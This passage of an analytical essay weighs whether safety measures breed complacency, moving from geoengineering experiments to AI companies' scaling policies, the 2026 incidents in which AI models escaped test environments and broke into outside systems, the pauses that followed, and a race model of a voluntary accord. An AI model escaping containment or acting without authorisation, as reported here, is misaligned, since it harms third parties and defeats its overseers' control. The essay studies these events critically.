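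*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* used real Facebook posts, shown to about 340,000 people on behalf of a large American environmental group. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024), some posts presented geoengineering as part of a sensible mix of policies, while others called it a "techno-fix" or an excuse for Big Oil. The researchers counted likes and newsletter sign-ups and compared them with those for ordinary posts about cutting emissions. Mentioning geoengineering made little difference, except when the messenger or framing was extreme. Because liking a post costs nothing, these results are weaker evidence of how people behave than the offset experiment, despite the much larger sample.

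SRM360 describes a 2019 study by Raimi and colleagues in which wording also mattered. Support for emission cuts fell when people read that geoengineering was a "great solution" and that little else would be needed to stop the worst effects of climate change, but not when the description was neutral or very negative. Similarly, in the nudge experiments, people supported a carbon tax more when they knew how little the nudge would do.

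### Games with a shared disaster

Laboratory games, unlike surveys, make people consider what others will do. In Cherry's *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, groups of players could pay to reduce the damage from a coming disaster, as countries can pay to cut emissions. When they could also deploy geoengineering, they invested more on average in cutting emissions. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) varied how well the technology worked and how certain its effects were, and found that the technology generally increased cooperation. One possible reason is that players who dislike the geoengineering someone else might deploy can try to make it unnecessary.

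*Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* put one player in each group in charge of whether to use geoengineering. The other players didn't reduce their mitigation efforts when geoengineering was available. But Kline (2022), one of the researchers, explains in *New paper on moral hazard and geo-engineering* that the leaders were reluctant to use it because they expected the others to do less. Their reluctance left the groups with less protection.

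So a false belief in risk compensation can do harm too. If a government refuses a useful measure because it wrongly expects people to become careless, it loses all of the measure's direct benefit. The players faced only a simulated disaster in a short game, but real officials could make the leaders' mistake about masks or AI safety research as easily as about aerosols.

### Governments and companies

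These experiments are fairly reassuring about members of the public who read a balanced account. They provide much less evidence about governments and companies, which make most of the decisions that determine emissions. Merk and colleagues made this point about their own results.

Public opinion still matters because politicians often respond to what voters want on climate, as *Exposure to climate change information predicts public support for solar geoengineering* notes. If voters continue to support a carbon tax, a government has less excuse to drop it. But companies can lobby against a tax without having public support or feeling any safer. An oil company gains from a delay whether or not its managers believe that geoengineering will work. In *The Geoengineering Put*, geoengineering raises the value of fossil fuels, which would give their owners a reason to promote it.

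A company that wants to delay a tax would also choose how to describe geoengineering. It has no reason to use an experiment's balanced text when it could call geoengineering a great solution, the wording that did reduce support. The American politician Newt Gingrich has already used geoengineering as a reason to delay emission cuts, according to Foreign Policy. In 2009 the popular book *SuperFreakonomics* argued that spraying sulphur would be far cheaper than rebuilding the world economy without fossil fuels, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*. SRM360 thinks some interest groups will probably make this argument, but says few have done so openly so far.

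Emission cuts can also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them. Markusson and colleagues give the example of the computer models that governments use to plan how to meet climate targets. As emissions kept rising, modellers assumed that people would remove more and more carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. This kept the targets looking achievable without abrupt changes to the economy, although it was very uncertain whether anyone could remove that much. A survey of voters would not detect this kind of weakening. Markusson and colleagues doubt that better information for decision-makers would be enough, because some of the people who supply or use that information benefit from the optimistic version.

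Governments could also respond in the opposite way. Finus and Furini (2022) model countries deciding whether to join a climate agreement, and find conditions in which the threat that someone will deploy geoengineering helps hold a large agreement together. However, according to CHIP's *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny* (2026), players in a role-play at Queen Mary University of London negotiated over geoengineering and never reached an agreement. Scientists, military officers and former officials played governments, companies and campaign groups. The American and Chinese teams refused rules that might limit their own research, and a fictional group funded by the fossil fuel industry obstructed cooperation while claiming to support independent science. One role-play can't show how real governments would behave, but it included pressures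 that the experiments on individuals leave out.

The history of climate adaptation doesn't settle the question either. In the 1990s, Al Gore and other environmentalists opposed talk of adapting to climate change, for example by building sea walls, because they thought it would distract people from cutting emissions. Adaptation is now an ordinary part of climate policy, and Gore supports it. But SRM360's *Facts and Myths* notes that nobody can tell whether adaptation slowed emission cuts, because we can't compare our world with one that went without it. Experts disagree about how solar geoengineering would affect emission cuts. SRM360 asked 29 of them in November 2025, and *Navigating Plan C* describes a range of views, with some expecting it to slow the cuts and others to speed them up.

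## Voluntary AI safety commitments and the incidents of 2026

Unlike solar geoengineering, AI companies' own safety policies have been in use since 2023. These are weak measures because the companies write them, judge their own compliance and can change them. The stronger alternative is usually a binding law. In July 2026, AI models broke into several organisations' computers during tests. The incidents gave developers reason to think their systems were more dangerous than they had believed, so their response is evidence about whether perceived risk changes conduct.

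### Responsible scaling policies

A responsible scaling policy ties a company's safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated level of capability, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

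Anthropic was supposed to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy also allowed exceptions. Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

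The policy had some direct effect. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content, and the company put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first one, and nine more companies have since done the same.

### A conditional pause or false assurance?

In 2023 some campaigners wanted companies to stop training more powerful models immediately. Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, replied that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end, and that a responsible scaling policy states the condition for ending it. Hubinger worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. He thought companies would agree to such a policy more readily than to an immediate stop, because the restrictions would apply to models they hadn't built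 yet.

His plan was for companies to make voluntary commitments, which governments would then turn into binding rules. He thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies had accepted a standard and the other 20% were going ahead without it. He also argued that political influence grows with use, since American presidents who get laws through Congress tend to find the next ones easier to pass.

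Hubinger admitted that the policies had a gap. Researchers could test fairly reliably whether a model *could* do something dangerous if it tried, but not whether it *would* try. He wanted companies to include an explicit placeholder in their policies for the second kind of test, and to stop at that point if nobody had developed one.

A critic who had worked on AI standards argued that the policies reassured people more than they protected them. American nuclear regulators specify that a reactor design may suffer core damage at most once in 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy described some dangers as "unlikely" without specifying whether that meant one in ten or one in a thousand, so nobody could check whether the company had kept the risk acceptably low. The critic also objected to letting a company continue because its competitors were worse, since every company thinks it is one of the good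 ones. The critic proposed calling the policies "voluntary safety commitments" and stating at the top that they might not be enough and that governments shouldn't adopt them as they stood. Collman later suggested something similar for debate research.

If the critic was right, the policies could do harm in both ways. Executives who overestimate their safeguards may build more dangerous models (risk compensation), and lawmakers who think the companies can be safe without slowing down may not write a stricter law (opportunity cost).

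Supporters didn't claim the policies were sufficient. One who had helped develop the idea thought a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold, but that an enforced worldwide pause would cut it further. This supporter expected voluntary policies to make effective regulation more likely by giving governments something concrete to copy. Without that expectation, the supporter would have had serious reservations about them. Another supporter thought the real disagreement was over timing. If AI became dangerous very quickly, governments might get only one chance to regulate it, and a weak first rule would waste that chance, but he expected them to get many more.

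By early 2025 the plan was in some trouble. A reader who posted a review under Hubinger's article saw no likely way to get good policies at 80% of companies in time, and noted that even Anthropic hadn't yet set requirements for ASL-4. The reader thought that policies backed by regulation might be "pauses done right" but that voluntary ones weren't. Hubinger replied that regulation had always been the second step of his plan.

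### Dropping the pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which no longer included the pledge. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also found its thresholds much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was inconclusive. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments to act, but this kind of evidence was too weak. It added that the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than safety, and that a company acting alone might not be able to provide the strictest safeguards. Williams and Freund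 report that Anthropic also thought the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. For future safeguards, the old policy started with strict requirements that Anthropic could relax if competitors didn't match them. The new policy starts with looser requirements that Anthropic tightens if competitors tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July.

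There is little sign that the voluntary policy made people too complacent to keep the pledge. Anthropic's stated reasons for dropping it concerned competitors, politics and feasibility. But dropping the pledge may have an opportunity cost. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have pushed others to act. They do not expect the same reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead. They were less worried than some others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

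The policies did lead to some laws. Williams and Freund describe them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, and Anthropic also says they helped to inform these rules. This is better evidence than anyone had in 2023 that voluntary policies can be a stepping stone to laws. However, the companies were already doing much of what the laws require, which is to write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The laws are stronger than the policies because a company can't repeal them, but they didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge. As with secondary seat belt laws, we can't tell whether lawmakers would otherwise have passed something stricter or nothing at all.

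### What developers did after the break-ins

Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, reported on 30 July, in which Claude models got into real computer systems because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during another test.

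Both companies held back some of their work that year:

| When | What the company did | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| From early April | Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work | Its own concerns about what its Mythos model could do |
| After the July break-in | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | The break-in |
| 7 August | OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model that didn't meet stricter security rules | Its own tests of Astra |
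| Summer | Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks | The incidents involving Claude |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold | Both the break-in and the Astra tests |

A company might slow down because outsiders are alarmed or because its own staff have learned something from testing. The difference matters for opportunity cost because anything that calms the public also reduces the pressure on companies that respond mainly to public alarm, but it may not do so for companies that respond to their own tests.

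The pause of 7 August is the clearest case of a company responding to a test. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that evaluations over the previous few days had shown big advances in Astra's hacking ability, and that the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out a "critical" level. But OpenAI read those results just weeks after the break-in, which had probably made it readier to take them seriously. Anthropic's move in April is also more likely to have been a response to its own findings, since it came months before the break-ins. Gizmodo places the move around the time that Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns.

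The other pauses are harder to classify, because the July break-in was both a public embarrassment and a very informative test. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a technology executive who said researchers were worried because the problem was apparently more widespread and had lasted longer than they first thought. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". This is the gap between perceived and actual risk that Collman described, and it arose in the kind of test that Hubinger had said nobody could yet do reliably.

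Companies' public statements are also a poor guide to how worried they are. In August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too (Nolan, 2026).

The order of events fits the idea that greater worry led to more caution, and OpenAI itself says it slowed down to meet its safety standards. But the order alone doesn't show that worry caused the slowdown. A company whose test environment has failed has to repair it anyway, and it has an obvious reason to present the repairs as caution.

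Even if worry caused every pause, the effect was modest. Shah had argued that perceived risk has very little influence on how fast developers proceed. Two of the leading developers did pause some kinds of training for weeks, but two weeks is about 4% of a year, the pauses covered only part of the companies' training, and OpenAI continued its other research and product work.

The end of OpenAI's pause is more relevant to risk compensation than its beginning. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. As Trammell's model predicts, better safeguards made the company willing to do training it had been unwilling to do before. A sensible safety rule would also allow training to resume once safeguards had improved, so the restart doesn't show that the safeguards did harm.

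Whether the new safeguards raised or lowered the risk depends on what OpenAI would have done without them. Suppose the run had a 4% chance of causing a serious incident without the safeguards and a 1% chance with them. If OpenAI would otherwise have cancelled the run, the safeguards raised the risk from zero to 1%. If it would have gone ahead anyway, they cut the risk from 4% to 1%. With these figures, the safeguards reduced expected risk if there was more than a 25% chance that OpenAI would have gone ahead without them. The chance was probably higher than that, since its rivals were still building new models.

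### A voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia joined the President in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan (2026) summarises its terms in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each company agrees to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, and doesn't require companies to publish the audits or limit how fast they develop AI.

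Gan, an economist, models what this would do in a race between three companies. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going faster gives a company a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any of the companies ruins all of them. Gan works out how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a racing company would accept it:

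required reduction = *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

*N*, the number of companies, multiplies *r*, the monthly loss from waiting (0.25%), because each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The second part comes from the contest and depends on *κ*, how much arriving earlier improves a company's odds (about 7.5% a month), and *π*, the prize share (0.5). With three companies, the two parts are 0.75% and 7.5%, about 8.3% in total. If a rule slowed every company equally, the total would be only 0.25%, so companies would accept much longer delays.

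In the main scenario, racing companies devote half of their computing power to capability and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would devote almost none to capability, take 69 months instead of 18, and have a 5.8% chance of catastrophe. The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan assumes 25% instead, a common rule lowers the chance to 3.8%.

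The accord doesn't change how much each company gains from going faster. Its audits could still lower the risk by improving safety research, but the companies would then respond by racing harder:

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe if companies don't speed up | Computing power they choose to spend on capability | Chance of catastrophe after they speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
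| As now | 75.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 25% higher | 63.0% | 61.3% | 66.1% |
| 50% higher | 51.1% | 78.1% | 59.1% |
| 100% higher | 31.6% | 95.0% | 44.0% |

Risk compensation by the companies cancels 26 to 34% of the gain, so *f* on Evans's scale is about −0.3. Trammell found much more compensation for a cautious developer with no rivals. Gan's companies are already racing, so they have less restraint to give up.

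Gan's results also bear on Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. In the model, if one company almost stops its capability research, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. However, the model leaves out Anthropic's main worry, that a company that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research.

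All of these figures depend on made-up inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, the model can't explain why companies would race as fast as Gan assumes. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, though not for a race at full speed.

### Could the accord replace a law?

Gan's model doesn't cover whether the accord makes a binding law less likely. The accord might do so, because Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found that voluntary programmes reduced the demand for regulation most when a whole industry joined. But the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so the accord could instead lead to a law. A law that codified these steps would still leave each company free to choose its own speed.

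Public opinion is a weaker barrier to this kind of substitution than it seems. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Respondents chose proposals that prioritized safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritized innovation. Their preference for government regulation over self-regulation by companies was only about a quarter as large. Americans preferred government regulation, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Even the less popular options got ratings above the midpoint of the scale. Many people who want AI to be safer might therefore be content with an accord, as long as they believed it worked.

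The accord could reduce support for a law if it makes AI companies look more trustworthy. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 American survey and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down or banning some of it, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. These are only correlations, however, and both surveys predate the 2026 break-ins.

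### When preventing failures prevents warnings

In September 2026 a post on an online forum argued that some safety work has an opportunity cost because it prevents visible failures. Failures such as the Hugging Face break-in make companies spend more on safety and make governments readier to regulate. When safety work prevents them, people stay calmer, and companies and governments do less. Outside researchers may then be replacing work that a few more failures would have prompted. This mechanism is like Wilde's thermostat, but it controls a society's effort on safety rather than one driver's speed.

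People can no longer rely on failures to prompt more caution once AI systems are able to take over, because the next failure could be the catastrophe itself. If safety is likely to be inadequate at that point, the best hope may be a treaty, and people may not agree to one without some alarming failures first. The author concluded that preventing small failures could be slightly harmful before AI systems can take over, but would be essential afterwards. Other work, such as research on how to verify a treaty, doesn't remove these warnings. The author also recommended funding political advocacy, so that someone has a plan ready when a warning comes.

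The history of the two treaties gives this some support. The American campaign against nuclear testing faded once the milk was safe, and talks on CFCs sped up after scientists found the ozone hole. But nobody left the ozone hole in place to make governments act, and there are good reasons not to leave AI dangers unaddressed for that purpose.

The five organisations that OpenAI's models hacked had not agreed to serve as a warning, and a failure alarming enough to produce a treaty would probably hurt many more people.

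People may also ignore the warning. AI advanced quickly between 2023 and early 2026, yet Anthropic found that governments had been slow to act on safety. Less than three months after the July break-in, the White House and the companies agreed to an accord with no penalties. Stronger rules may still follow, but if a failure leads only to promises, people have been hurt with little benefit to safety.

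Nobody can choose how large a failure will be. Suppose a strict law would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4%, and a visible failure would make that law 5 percentage points more likely. The failure would then lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 points. But if it also had a 1% chance of getting out of control and becoming a catastrophe, it would add about 1 point. Allowing it would make sense only if it made the law at least 17 points more likely, even without counting the people it would harm if it stayed under control. Anthropic didn't know how badly its models could behave until they behaved that way, so developers can't ensure that only small failures happen.

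The better answer is to get the warnings without the failures. OpenAI's announcement about Astra alarmed people with a test result, and companies could report near misses in the same way. Outside testers can help, but they depend on the companies for access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Lawrence Chan, a former tester, said that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that a model can do harm during training or internal tests, so a check just before release may come too late. A law that guaranteed testers earlier access would produce more warnings and probably fewer victims.

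### Are developers holding back now?

The 2024 objection to Trammell, that AI developers showed no meaningful restraint, is no longer quite right. In 2026 OpenAI delayed its largest training run, Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, and both companies paused some training. Better safeguards would make each company more willing to go ahead with what it held back, so risk compensation matters more than it did in 2024.

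Risk compensation probably still cancels only part of the benefit of safety research. The known training pauses lasted weeks, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop if its safeguards aren't ready. Companies that would soon have gone ahead anyway are safer with better safeguards. Compensation is most likely to offset the benefit of work that companies have made a condition of restarting, such as isolating models and monitoring them during training. It is much less likely to offset the benefit of tests that reveal unexpected dangers.

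This could change if companies slowed down together. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quotes Anthropic's call for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Developers under such a system might hold back a great deal, and the effect of safety research would then depend on what the rules limited. If the rules limited only the estimated risk, companies could use every improvement in safety to go faster, and the risk might never fall. A direct limit on capability, as in Trammell's example, would prevent this.
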